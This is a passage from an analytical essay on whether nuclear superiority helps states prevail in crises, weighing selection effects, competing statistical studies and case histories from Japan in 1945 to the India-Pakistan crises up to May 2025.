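The Soviet interviews complicate this picture, because the officials feared an American first strike whether or not they knew how well the United States could track their submarines. An opponent can fear an advantage it has not seen, or one that does not exist. Still, the United States won none of its three crises with the Soviet Union between 1979 and 1984, when it may have had a hidden lead. This is weak evidence that hidden leads do not help, because Glaser doubts that two of the crises were nuclear, and Soviet troops were already in Afghanistan when the third began.

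## Does the choice to enter a crisis hide or create the effect?

A government that knows its opponent's arsenal will take it into account before a crisis begins. If Sudland knows that Norland has three times as many warheads, it can give way early, avoid the quarrel, or stand firm because the issue matters to it more than the danger. Usually only standing firm produces a crisis, so the weak states in crisis data are the ones that cared most about the issue. Political scientists call this a selection effect.

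Suppose Norland makes demands on 100 states with far fewer warheads than it has, and on 100 states with as many:

| | 100 weaker states | 100 equal states |
|---|---|---|
| Give in before a crisis starts | 80 | 40 |
| Resist, then give in | 10 | 30 |
| Resist and prevail | 10 | 30 |
| Norland's success rate in crises | 50% | 50% |
| Norland's success rate overall | 90% | 70% |

Superiority is worth 20 percentage points to Norland, but a researcher who studied only the crises would conclude that it was worth nothing.

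### A crisis as a filter

Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, compares a crisis to a filter that gradually separates out the most determined states. A leader who threatens in public and then backs down usually loses support at home, so a state unwilling to fight will avoid threatening an opponent it expects to resist. At each later step, less determined states are again more likely to drop out. The more resistance a challenger expected at the start, the more determined it must have been to go ahead.

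This leads to the odd prediction that deterrent threats made after a challenge should fail most often where they are most believable, because in those cases the challenger expected resistance and went ahead anyway. In Fearon's argument, a more credible threat would still be more likely to work in any single crisis. The pattern appears only when one compares crises with different kinds of challengers.

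Fearon used the idea to explain a dispute over 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third state came to the victim's defense. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successful deterrent threats, almost 60 percent. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein discarded most of the cases, often because they doubted that one side seriously intended to attack or the other to defend. They kept ten and found at most two successes. Fearon argued that by keeping only the serious threats, Lebow and Stein had kept the challengers who were hardest to deter. Ten cases are too few to establish this, but it explains how both pairs of researchers could have read the same history competently and reached different results.

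His best illustration is July 1914. Austria already believed that Serbia would fight, so Serbia's mobilization did nothing to stop the Austrian attack. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, apparently thought Russia about as likely to fight as not, and went ahead with that risk in mind. He thought British intervention less likely, and when Britain's foreign secretary finally gave a fairly clear warning on July 29, Bethmann twice cabled Vienna to urge restraint, although he still had reason to suspect a bluff. The British warning had more effect than the threats he and Austria had expected, but it came too late.

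In a second article from 1994, Fearon modeled a crisis as a contest in which backing down harms a leader more the longer the confrontation lasts. Once a crisis begins, publicly visible military strength has no direct effect on who backs down, because both sides took it into account when they entered. Downes and Glaser accept this but think Fearon goes too far in predicting that threats by strongly committed defenders will tend to fail. If both sides are strongly committed, they argue, each should be equally likely to back down.

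### How selection can make an advantage look larger

Selection can also make strength look more useful in a crisis than it is. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, points out that challengers choose the issue as well as the opponent. A weak state will rarely challenge a strong one over an issue vital to the strong state, but it may do so over one the strong state might not care about. If the strong state responds firmly, the challenger learns that it guessed wrong and backs off.

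Suppose challengers back down 80 percent of the time over minor issues and 40 percent of the time over vital ones, whichever side has more warheads. Suppose also that states with more warheads face 90 challenges over minor issues and 10 over vital ones, while states with fewer face 30 over minor issues and 70 over vital ones. The states with more warheads will win 76 percent of their crises and the others 52 percent, even though warheads don't affect how a challenge over a given issue ends. In this example, superiority deters challenges over vital issues but doesn't help a state outlast its opponent once a crisis begins.

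Fearon found a pattern like this in Huth and Russett's data on 58 crises. Deterrence succeeded in 16 of the 19 crises (84 percent) in which the defender's advantage in the troops it could mobilize was above average, and in 18 of the other 39 (46 percent). The 19 include Guatemala's threats in 1975 and 1977 against Belize, which Britain defended, and a 1921 dispute in which the United States protected Costa Rica from Panama. In most of them, a small state was testing a major power over some distant interest. Stronger defenders did succeed more often, as the conventional theory predicts, but perhaps because of what the challengers had chosen to fight about.

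Several of the American victories in Kroenig's data could have the same explanation. Moscow may have thought that Washington would tolerate a submarine base at Cienfuegos in 1970, and changed its mind when Washington objected. If so, the United States could have won even if its lead in warheads did not make it more willing to risk nuclear war over the base.

Choosing opponents more cautiously would also inflate the effect. If states with large arsenals avoid threatening anyone who looks determined, they will win most of the confrontations they do enter. Downes and Glaser accept that this could bias the record of nuclear threats toward success, but they consider it a minor problem for their study because they want to know when such threats work, not how often.

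### Choosing how much to demand

Challengers also choose the size of their demands, so Norland and a weaker state could succeed equally often but gain very different shares of an island. During the 2013 debate, a game theorist at the University at Buffalo showed in a post on the Duck of Minerva why a strong state might demand so much.

In his example, a strong challenger would end a war holding 80 percent of a disputed territory, and a weak one 20 percent. For half of all defenders, fighting would feel as bad as losing another 10 percent of the territory, and for the other half, who are more resolved, as bad as losing another 1 percent. Neither challenger knows which kind of defender it is facing.

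| | Strong challenger | Weak challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Share it would take in a war | 80% | 20% |
| Largest demand that all defenders accept | 81% | 21% |
| Largest demand that half of them accept | 90% | 30% |
| Success rate of the larger demand | 50% | 50% |
| Average share after making the larger demand | 85% | 25% |

The strong challenger can have 81 percent of the territory for certain. If it demands 90, it has an even chance of getting 90 or of getting 80 by fighting, for an average of 85 before subtracting any losses from war. The gamble is worth taking if a war would bring losses of less than eight points. The same limit applies to the weak challenger, which can have 21 percent for certain or gamble for an average of 25. If both gamble, even 500 crises with each type of challenger would not show the strong challenger's advantage.

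Strength can even look like a disadvantage. If the strong challenger would lose four points in a war and the weak one 12, only the strong one will risk a large demand. Its threats will then succeed half the time, while the weak challenger's modest demands will always succeed. The post suggests that the United States may fail so often because it is rich and secure enough to push its opponents to the brink of war. That could also explain why nuclear challengers in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data succeeded less often than others.

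But the example is less damaging to Sechser and Fuhrmann if nuclear weapons work by making war more frightening. As an extension that is not in the post, suppose the weak challenger gets a bomb and war becomes ten points worse for every defender. All defenders would now accept a demand for 31 percent, and half would accept 40. Demanding 40 would yield an average of at most 30, so the challenger would demand 31 instead, and its success rate would rise from 50 to 100 percent. Whether an advantage appears in success rates therefore depends on how it works, which researchers don't know in advance.

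The post concludes that researchers should compare changes in military power with changes in who gets what. Nobody has a good measure of who gets what, so the author suspects the question may be unanswerable.

### Trying to correct for selection

Kroenig's main response was a two-stage model. The first stage estimates how likely each pair of nuclear states was to enter a crisis. The second estimates who won, allowing for unmeasured factors that may have affected both entry and outcome. For example, if a state entered a crisis that its small arsenal made unlikely, the model can allow for some unmeasured quality in that state, such as determination. In this model, states with nuclear superiority were still more likely to win. Kroenig also adjusted for which side started the crisis, since that side may care more about the issue.

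A two-stage model works best if the researcher knows of a factor that affects whether a crisis starts but not who wins it. One is hard to find here. Distance, for example, affects how often states quarrel, but Kroenig found that it is also correlated with who wins. Without such a factor, the correction depends heavily on the assumption that unmeasured qualities follow a bell curve. Higgins and colleagues found that inferences from Kroenig's data already depended greatly on the choice of statistical model, and the second stage uses the same 20 crises.

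Another problem is that a state's chance of victory may rise with its advantage and then fall. A state may gain from a lead over a slightly weaker opponent, but a vastly weaker opponent may resist only when it is desperate, and the stronger state may then do badly. The usual probit or two-stage model can't capture this pattern, because each variable can only raise the probability or only lower it. Signorino and Tarar (2006) tested a model of strategic choice on earlier deterrence data and found that outcomes did not rise or fall steadily with many of the variables that states consider. Signorino (2002), in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*, had already noted that researchers were adopting selection models without clearly understanding how they relate to models of strategic choice. Kroenig's correction is therefore better than none, but it is weak evidence that selection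 did not produce his result.

Adjusting for who started the crisis helps even less. Governments and historians often disagree about who started it, and the adjustment provides no information about the disputes that never became crises.

The opposite objection applies to Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings. Nuclear states may have made threats only in the hardest cases, which would hide a real advantage. But high-stakes demands were less common among nuclear challengers than among others, which is good evidence against the simplest version of this objection.

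But the comparison doesn't account for the size of demands, because a demand for a tenth of a province and a demand for all of it both concern territory. Lower stakes can make it easier for the target to comply, but they can also make it harder to believe that the challenger would carry out its threat. Downes and Glaser add that Sechser and Fuhrmann did not consider selection in their case studies of actual nuclear threats, where it might matter most.

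Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, examined who starts crises. If superiority frightens weaker states, its effect should be strongest when governments compare forces and decide whether a confrontation is worth the risk. Using original data on strategic nuclear forces, Suh found that a superior arsenal did not make a nuclear-armed opponent less likely to start a crisis. The result held with several measures of the nuclear balance.

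This counts against the claim that superiority has a large deterrent effect that crisis data cannot show. But crises between nuclear powers are so rare that a moderate effect could easily go undetected. If superiority reduced the number of crises that opponents start by a third, better-armed states would start 12 of 20 crises and worse-armed states eight. Twenty coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about half the time. Suh's finding also leaves open Fearon's possibility that weaker states start as many crises but over less important issues, and it does not cover weaker states that give in when a stronger state makes a demand.

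### The weak states that stay

In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, Fanlo and Sukin build their theory on those concessions, which leave only the most determined of the much weaker states to enter a crisis. They argue that these states are willing to raise the risk of nuclear war, which deters the stronger side.

They coded the outcomes in six ways to test whether their finding that superiority helps only between arsenals of similar size depended on the disputed cases. In one version they treated allies as a single side. In another they dropped every crisis without a visible and significant nuclear threat, which partly addresses Downes and Glaser's objection that most of these crises had little to do with nuclear weapons. A large lead brought no advantage in any version, according to Sukin's 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

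The paper reports that heavily outnumbered states deterred successfully 82 percent of the time, but the underlying data record whether each state achieved its goals. The figure therefore seems to mean that the stronger side usually failed to win. It does not show that the stronger side was about to attack and held back.

The statistical pattern fits the theory well, but the policy advice does not follow from it. The Carnegie paper warns that an American nuclear buildup could backfire, because superiority may be a disadvantage against weaker opponents. But if many weak states give in before a crisis begins, a buildup might persuade a few more to do so, so that only the most stubborn appear in the data. The United States would then win a smaller share of its crises while getting its way more often. The paper also says that China might act more aggressively over Taiwan if it had as many warheads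 as the United States. That concern is hard to explain if the present American lead is worthless.

Downes and Glaser agree that states drop out of crises according to their interests and capabilities, but they see no reason to assume that the state with fewer warheads will generally care more about the dispute. North Korea may care more about its own survival than the United States does, but a large nuclear power can also have vital interests in a dispute, as the Soviet Union and the United States both did over Cuba.

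Theory also gives some support for caution about superiority. In *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, Debs (2026) modeled a world in which the nuclear balance matters militarily and a state might even escape mutual destruction. Even then, greater nuclear capability clearly improved a state's security only under narrow conditions.

### Threats the target did not expect

If selection removes the effect of visible strength, strength should still matter when the target had no chance to consider it. Downes and Glaser base their own theory on this idea and divide nuclear compellent threats into two pathways.

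In the first pathway, the target sees the danger coming. It has passed up several chances to concede, so it probably has strong interests, strong forces or both. The same is true of the challenger. The two are then well matched, and nothing known beforehand, including the warhead count, will predict the winner. The result depends on what they do during the crisis to show how much they care. In the second pathway, the target entered the dispute without thinking about nuclear weapons, and a surprise threat forces it to take them into account. A challenger that could do far more nuclear damage than it would suffer should therefore have an advantage.

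They identify ten threats and class four as surprises: Japan in 1945, Suez in 1956, Cuba in 1962 and Egypt in 1973. Two of these, Japan and Cuba, succeeded. Of the other six, only the second Soviet threat to China in 1969 succeeded. This difference is in the direction they expect, but if surprise had no effect, a difference at least this favorable to surprise threats would still occur by chance about one time in three. The Suez and Egypt failures are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the Soviet Union could not yet reach Britain or France with nuclear weapons and the American message to Egypt was barely a threat.

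The classification requires a lot of judgement. Nikita Khrushchev knew about the American arsenal in 1962, but Downes and Glaser count Cuba partly as a surprise because he expected to make his missiles operational before Washington discovered them, and so gave little weight to a nuclear confrontation when he decided to send them. They also say that Mao Zedong probably did not consider Soviet nuclear weapons at all when he ordered the ambush of 1969. That sounds like a surprise too, but they class it as selection because he remained in the crisis after the first Soviet nuclear threat. Their choice is reasonable, but a reader who classified either case differently would get a different pattern.

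Downes and Glaser partly solve this problem by treating surprise as a matter of degree. A government that thinks nuclear war very unlikely will give the nuclear balance little weight at first, and more as the danger grows. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, leaders on both sides expected a quick Russian victory, and few thought nuclear weapons would matter much. Nuclear weapons became more relevant once the invasion stalled. This version is more realistic but harder to test, because testing it requires knowing how likely each leader thought a nuclear threat was.

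### Japan, August 1945

Japan is the purest case of surprise, because its leaders did not know that the atomic bomb existed. On July 26, 1945, the United States and Britain demanded unconditional surrender in the Potsdam Declaration and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if Japan refused. They did not say what form the destruction would take, so Japanese leaders could reasonably have expected more of the firebombing their cities were already suffering.

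On August 6 an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima, killing at least 70,000 people in the initial blast. President Truman then warned that if Japan still refused the Allied terms, it could expect "a rain of ruin from the air". A second bomb killed another 35,000 people in Nagasaki on August 9. The Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria the same day, and Japan accepted the terms on August 15.

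By the summer of 1945, three and a half years of fighting had shown both governments how strong the other was and how much it cared about the outcome. Japan was losing, but its leaders hoped that the losses the United States would suffer in finishing the war would persuade it to offer better terms. In Downes and Glaser's theory, Japan had already taken these facts into account, so they could not explain a sudden surrender. The bomb was new, and it gave the United States a way to keep destroying Japanese cities without suffering the losses that Japan was counting on.

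The Soviet invasion was also new. Moscow had been neutral in the war with Japan, and Japanese leaders had hoped it would help them negotiate. The invasion ended that hope and opened another front. American firebombing had burned many cities before August without producing a surrender, so there is some reason to doubt that losing two more was decisive. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack, while Richard Frank gives more to the bomb.

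The Japanese government clearly believed the American threat. According to Hasegawa, most cabinet members knew by the day after Hiroshima that more atomic bombs might follow. Yet the cabinet remained divided even after both bombs and the Soviet invasion, and Japan surrendered only because Emperor Hirohito personally intervened. He had no formal power to overrule his ministers, who obeyed out of deference. Downes and Glaser think it may be impossible to tell which shock influenced him most, but conclude that the bombings played at least a significant part.

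That conclusion seems right, and it is enough to show that nuclear weapons can help compel a government to accept a very large demand. It is much less useful for judging the effect of nuclear superiority, because Japan had no nuclear weapons, the United States had already used two, and every later government has known that such weapons exist.

### Concessions before any threat

Nuclear weapons might bring their largest advantage in disputes that never become crises. If a weak state expects a nuclear threat and gives up what its opponent wants before the threat is made, neither the ICB nor the MCT data will record a success.

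Downes and Glaser doubt that targets have conceded in advance to avoid a nuclear threat. States that respect the norm against using nuclear weapons would not threaten to use them over small matters, so any such concessions would have been large. Historians would notice large concessions, and Downes and Glaser know of none. They also think a target would do better to wait, because the challenger might never make the threat, and if it did, the target could usually still concede in time to avoid an attack.

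Downes and Glaser's argument works fairly well for explicit nuclear threats, but it is less convincing for the general influence of a large arsenal, which might lead a neighbor to drop a minor claim or avoid raising one. If leaders lose support by backing down in public, as Fearon argues, a weak government also has good reason to concede quietly before anyone makes a demand. Fanlo and Sukin's theory requires many weak states to do this. If Downes and Glaser are right that early concessions hardly ever happen, Fanlo and Sukin need another reason why the weak states that do enter crises are so determined.

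Nicholas Anderson, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro proposed in 2019 that acquiring nuclear weapons can itself bring concessions, which they called "general nuclear compellence". When a weak state gets the bomb, a war against it becomes much more dangerous, so stronger opponents may accommodate it even if it makes no threat. Their argument is about having any nuclear weapons at all, so it would hold even if the new nuclear state had far fewer than its opponents.

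Downes and Glaser object that three of the four cases offered in support of the idea involve concessions from allies. Only the China case involves an adversary. After China tested its first bomb in 1964, the United States eventually downgraded its relations with Taiwan and, in 1979, formally recognized the communist government in Beijing. But Washington also wanted China's help in isolating the Soviet Union, and Downes and Glaser find no direct evidence that the Chinese bomb influenced the decision. The 15-year gap between the test and recognition also weakens the argument.

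## What do the crises between India and Pakistan show?

Kroenig's data stop in 2001, but India and Pakistan have had more crises since then, so we can check theories built on older confrontations against newer ones. These crises are fairly easy to compare because the same two states face each other every time, mostly over Kashmir, which both claim and which the Line of Control divides. A history of the rivalry from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that three wars between 1947 and 1971 failed to settle the dispute. It lists six more conflicts and crises since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

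### Who had more warheads?

Kroenig estimates that India had nearly three times as many warheads as Pakistan in 1999, a nuclear ratio of a little under 0.75. He averaged several estimates, but Higgins and colleagues point out that he doesn't name them, and one outlier could change the average considerably. The estimates they found range from effectively zero to 90 warheads for India and from 24 to 90 for Pakistan.

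The ranges are so wide because nobody outside the two governments has counted the weapons. Analysts estimate how much plutonium and enriched uranium each country has produced, then work out how many bombs that would make. According to the Stimson Center, Kroenig's reading of the Kargil war relies heavily on a calculation of this kind by David Albright, a specialist in nuclear materials. Such a calculation gives the number of warheads a country could have built, which may be far from the number it has. Suppose India had material for 60 bombs and had assembled 15, while Pakistan had material for 20 and had assembled 18. India would have three times as much material as Pakistan but slightly fewer weapons.

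Pakistan may have been ahead of India in nuclear weapons. Higgins and colleagues cite declassified US Defense Department documents suggesting that Pakistan had turned most of its fissile material into weapons by the end of the 1990s and India had not. Several American military and intelligence officials doubted that India was ahead. If Pakistan was ahead in both 1999 and 2001–02, Kroenig's count would change from 14 wins for better-armed states and four for worse-armed ones to 12 and six.

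Later estimates don't show a clear leader either. South Asian Voices' *The Start of a New Race for Nuclear Superiority?*, which extends Kroenig's analysis to 2016, also counts the bombs each country could have made. It puts India ahead from 1998 until mid-2007 and Pakistan ahead after that. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan about 170, which makes India's share of the combined total 0.53. India also builds many of its newer missiles to reach China, so it would probably be willing to use only some of its warheads against Pakistan.

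### Kashmir in 1990 and the tests of 1998

An uprising against Indian rule began in Kashmir in 1989. India accused Pakistan of arming the rebels and demanded that it stop, and by the spring of 1990 both countries had moved troops toward the border. Neither had declared that it had nuclear weapons, though both could probably have assembled some quickly. After American officials received reports that Pakistan was preparing a weapon, President George H. W. Bush sent an envoy, Robert Gates, to both capitals.

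The accuracy of those reports is still disputed. Downes and Glaser leave the episode off their list of nuclear compellent threats because they think Pakistan was signaling to the United States rather than India, hoping to get Washington involved. The troops went back, and neither country conceded anything over Kashmir.

In the 1998 crisis, India tested nuclear weapons on May 11 and 13. Pakistan followed on May 28 and 30, although President Clinton had offered it aid not to test. Both countries came under American sanctions and became declared nuclear powers. They didn't fight, and neither made a demand of the other. Kroenig's data include the episode, but it provides little evidence about who backs down under pressure, because neither country backed down.

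### Kargil, 1999

In the winter of 1998–99 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control near the town of Kargil and occupied mountain posts that Indian troops had left for the season. From there they could shell the main road to Indian forces farther north. Pakistan said the intruders were Kashmiri fighters. India found them in early May and demanded that they leave.

India attacked uphill with infantry and artillery and, from late May, with aircraft. By early July it had retaken several of the most important peaks. On July 4 Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister, flew to Washington to ask for help. Clinton insisted on a withdrawal and offered little in return except a promise to take a personal interest in the Kashmir dispute. Sharif agreed, and the fighting ended later that month, after about 500 Indian soldiers had died. India had restored the old line. Pakistan had drawn the world's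 attention to Kashmir, but most governments blamed it for the war.

On Kroenig's theory, Pakistan retreated because India's larger arsenal let India run more risk. But India didn't behave like a state that felt safer than its opponent. It kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the line, although crossing would have let them cut the intruders' supply routes and might have saved many Indian lives. Pakistan made most of the nuclear threats, to deter India from widening the war. India's restraint is consistent with the threats having worked, but also with diplomatic calculation, since staying behind the line kept foreign governments on India's side.

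Three other explanations fit the facts better. The first is that India was winning on the ground, which explains when Sharif made his trip. *Threading the Needle* describes India as relying mainly on conventional force at Kargil and in 2001–02. But Pakistani troops still held some of the heights in early July, so India's army had not decided the outcome by itself.

American pressure probably made Sharif agree to a full withdrawal. His government needed international loans, and even China, its closest partner, would not support the operation. India was also defending the status quo. It had more to lose by conceding than Pakistan did, as Robert Jervis's argument about stakes would suggest, and the United States was more willing to take its side.

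Nuclear weapons may still have affected the result through their effect on the United States. Bruce Riedel, a White House aide who attended the July 4 meeting, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible deployment, and that Clinton confronted Sharif about it. If so, the danger of nuclear war gave the United States a strong reason to intervene, and that danger would have existed whichever country had more warheads. Showing that the warhead count mattered would require evidence that Sharif believed India was ahead and gave way partly for that reason. Such evidence is unlikely to exist if neither government knew the balance.

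### The standoff of 2001–02

Gunmen attacked the Indian parliament on December 13, 2001. India blamed two groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Muhammad. It demanded that Pakistan end its support for cross-border terrorism and hand over 20 suspects. According to Downes and Glaser, India sent 800,000 troops to the border to back up these demands.

In January Pakistan's ruler, General Pervez Musharraf, banned both groups and promised that nobody would use Pakistani territory for terrorism. India kept its army in place. In May gunmen killed soldiers and their families at an Indian army camp in Kashmir, and war again seemed close. Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, went to Islamabad in June and got Musharraf's promise to permanently stop militants from crossing the Line of Control. India began withdrawing its troops in October without having attacked.

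India's nuclear pressure on Pakistan was indirect. Apart from its missile movements and test, India threatened only to retaliate. Downes and Glaser give a further reason, close to brinkmanship, for counting a compellent threat. Pakistan had prepared its arsenal for first use, so an Indian invasion could have made nuclear escalation Pakistan's best option, and India would then have retaliated. By threatening to invade, India was pressuring Pakistan with the risk of a nuclear war that Pakistan would have to start.

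The ICB coders and Kroenig score the crisis as an Indian victory. Downes and Glaser score the threat as a failure, because Musharraf's concessions were superficial and he soon went back on them. They say the threat failed partly because India weakened it by leaving its troops idle on the border for months after Pakistan had moved its own forces into position.

The two codes measure different things, but much of the difference between them depends on when the outcome is measured. In June 2002, India had a ban on two militant groups and a public promise from Musharraf. By the end of the year, it still had none of the 20 suspects, and the promise looked less credible. Six years later, Lashkar-e-Taiba attacked Mumbai. South Asian Voices notes that the result could be called a defeat or a partial victory for India, since Pakistan never took decisive action against the groups. "Compromise" seems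 the fairest ICB score, and "victory" is hard to defend if India's basic goal was the one it announced.

It was hard to tell whether Pakistan had met the demand, because it denied supporting the militants and outsiders can't easily see whether a government has ended a secret program.

### Mumbai, Uri and Pulwama

Each of the next three crises also began with an attack in India, but India's response changed:

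| | 2008 | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai | Militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri | A bomber killed 40 paramilitary troops at Pulwama |
| Indian demand | Hand over suspects and shut down Lashkar-e-Taiba | Stop supporting militants | Stop supporting militants |
| Force used | None | Indian raids across the Line of Control | Indian air strike at Balakot; Pakistani air strikes the next day |
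| Nuclear signal | None of note | Pakistan's defense minister said its weapons were not showpieces | Pakistan convened the body that controls its nuclear weapons |
| Outside mediation | The United States urged restraint on India and arrests on Pakistan | Little | The United States and others pressed both sides to stop |
| India gained | A few arrests | A public show of retaliation | A precedent for bombing Pakistan beyond Kashmir |
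| Pakistan gained | It avoided an attack | It avoided having to respond | It shot down an Indian jet and won praise for returning the pilot |

The governments disagreed even about what had happened. After Uri, India announced a successful "surgical strike", and Pakistan denied that there had been one. After Balakot, India claimed to have killed 300 terrorists, while Pakistan's prime minister said the only losses were ten trees. These contradictions make the outcomes hard to code, but they probably helped to end the crises, because India could tell its public that it had punished Pakistan, and Pakistan could say that there was nothing to avenge.

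South Asian Voices nevertheless tries to score the crises up to 2016. India won two of the four crises that took place while it was ahead by that count, and arguably won the Uri crisis while it was behind. Pakistan did no better once it had the lead, and most of the later crises ended in stalemate or compromise. This simple tally shows no sign of the pattern that Kroenig found, though it doesn't adjust for other factors and several of the scores are debatable.

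### Four days in May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the Indus river system. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war. India attacked Pakistan on May 7.

*Four Days in May* (2025), a Stimson Center report by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs the fighting from official briefings, satellite images and debris. India's first strikes hit nine sites that it associated with militant groups and avoided Pakistani military targets. Two of the sites were deep inside Punjab, Pakistan's political and military heartland. Clary reads the strikes as a coercive signal that attacks in Kashmir could bring retaliation anywhere in Pakistan. They made less sense as an attempt to destroy the groups, because Pakistan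 had expected an attack and had been emptying likely targets. India said it had killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said 40 civilians had died.

Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets that night. Clary found evidence for up to four, and NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* lists four: a Rafale, a Mirage, a MiG-29 and a Sukhoi-30. India at first neither confirmed nor denied any losses. At the end of May, General Anil Chauhan, then its chief of defense staff, admitted that India had lost some jets but didn't say how many. India's restraint may have contributed to the losses, because it had chosen not to attack Pakistan's air defenses first. India later claimed to have shot down several Pakistani aircraft, which Pakistan denies.

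The fighting then escalated in steps that each side could see as a response to the other. Pakistan sent waves of drones over northern and western India on the next two nights, but publicly denied it. India answered by attacking air defense radars, including one in Lahore. Pakistanis who believed their government's denial saw this as a new act of aggression. In the early hours of May 10, India hit at least 11 military sites, including the Nur Khan air base near Pakistan's capital. Kristensen and Korda report that the Indian strikes hit air and missile bases thought to have nuclear missions.

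It is unclear whether Pakistan's attack was a response to India's strike on the Nur Khan air base. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters (carried by BusinessWorld) that the strike "left us with no option but to retaliate", but according to some Indian press accounts, India intercepted a Pakistani ballistic missile more than two hours before the base was hit. Pakistan claimed major damage at 15 Indian air bases that night, whereas India admitted limited damage at four places. Clary found no images showing more damage than India admitted, while satellite photographs confirmed damage at most of the Pakistani air bases that India named. Fewer than 200 people seem to have died in the four days, many of them in shelling along the Line of Control.

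There was less open nuclear signaling than in many earlier crises. On the morning of May 10 the Pakistani military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees nuclear weapons, but within about three hours the defense minister said that no meeting had been scheduled. Vice President JD Vance had called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business" on May 8, but on May 9 he phoned Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, after what officials described to CNN as alarming intelligence. The officials did not say what the intelligence was. Clary suggests that it may have concerned missile preparations or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces.

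### Who asked for the ceasefire?

The two governments give incompatible accounts of how the fighting stopped. India says that Pakistan asked for a ceasefire through the military hotline and that no outsider mediated. In August 2026 Chauhan, by then retired, added that India had more waves of strikes planned (Hindustan Times, *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'*, 2026). Pakistan's military spokesman said the day after the ceasefire that India had asked first. Pakistan also credited President Trump with mediating and nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize.

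In Clary's timeline, both Washington and the military hotline played a part in the ceasefire. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, spoke to Pakistan's army chief early on May 10 and offered American help in starting talks with India. Rubio also called India's foreign minister that morning. According to Indian officials, Pakistan's director of military operations first called his Indian counterpart at 9:15 a.m. and got no answer. They spoke at 1:15 p.m. and agreed on a ceasefire at 3:30 p.m. Trump announced it about two hours later. Rubio added that the two countries would discuss a broad set of issues at a neutral site, which India promptly denied.

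Pakistan's repeated calls suggest that it was more eager to stop than India. But India could have continued and chose not to, so it evidently did not think further strikes were worth the danger. Chauhan and Clary agree that Pakistan may have been willing to stop because it believed its own final strikes had worked. If they are right, Pakistan's poor information about the damage helped end the war.

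Both governments declared victory, and both claims could be correct under the ICB rule. India wanted to show that it could punish Pakistan beyond Kashmir, and it did. Pakistan wanted to show that India would suffer losses in such attacks, and the lost jets were good evidence of that. India got no verifiable end to militant attacks, though, and Pakistan did not get the talks on Kashmir it wanted. Neither country's result has an obvious connection with the difference of about 20 warheads between their arsenals.

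### What changed from one crisis to the next

India used steadily more force over these crises, although its nuclear position did not improve. According to estimates in South Asian Voices, India was ahead in 2001–02, when it mobilized but did not attack. It was behind when it attacked in 2016. In 2025, with the arsenals nearly equal, it fired cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases. If nuclear superiority made India bolder, we would expect it to have used more force in 2001–02 than in the later crises.

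India's conventional options had changed much more. The mobilization of 2001–02 took weeks, which gave Pakistan time to prepare and the United States time to intervene, so Indian planners afterward looked for faster ways to strike. By 2025 India had accurate missiles and armed drones that could hit distant targets without pilots crossing the border. Modi's government, in office since 2014, was also probably more willing than its predecessors to risk using force, since it did so after all three major attacks in Kashmir from 2016 on. With only one such government and one period of rapid rearmament, we can't separate the effect of the weapons from that of the leader.

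Nuclear weapons probably limited the fighting. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* links India's growing use of force to the belief on both sides that a crisis will not become nuclear. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), from the British-American security think tank BASIC, attributes the way out of such crises to a shared fear of nuclear war and a confidence that neither side will force the other to choose between humiliation and escalation. Both explanations require each country to have a usable arsenal, but they could hold even if the arsenals were the same size.

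Pakistan could have devastated Indian cities in any recent year, so these crises reveal little about what a very large lead would do. They are more useful for testing small leads, the only kind that Fanlo and Sukin found to help. India and Pakistan now have about the most evenly matched arsenals of any pair of nuclear rivals, yet it is hard to find a crisis between them that the difference in warhead numbers helps to explain.

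American involvement also varied and did not always help the same side. In 1999 the United States told Pakistan to withdraw, and in 2025 it offered talks. Pakistan's nuclear signals have sometimes seemed to be meant for Washington. Mediation also makes the outcome a worse guide to a state's resolve, because the state can stop before it reaches the most risk it would accept and can present the concession as a favor to the mediator.

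American mediation may be harder to use next time. In his 2026 State of the Union address, Trump said that the conflict would have become a nuclear war without American efforts. Foreign Affairs' *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) says such claims annoyed India, which insists that its disputes with Pakistan are bilateral. In August, Outlook India's *What India’s Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026) described India as narrowing the scope for talks. In November, Munir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador to the United Nations, warned in Geo News' *War is not an option* (2026) that India was creating conditions that could trigger another conflict.

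## Do people respond to the nuclear balance in experiments?

An experimenter can randomly assign who has more warheads. Half the volunteers might lead a fictional country with 300 warheads, and the other half its rival with 100. The two groups would be equally determined on average, and nobody could avoid the crisis by giving way beforehand, so the selection effects that distort the historical record would disappear. About 800 volunteers would usually be enough to detect a ten-point difference in how often each side concedes, whereas the historical record contains only 20 crises.

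The volunteers would face no real danger, though. They might also assume that a country with three times as many warheads has a bigger army, which would recreate the problem that Higgins and colleagues found in Kroenig's data. The experiment would also push every weak state into a crisis, including those that would have quietly conceded in real life.

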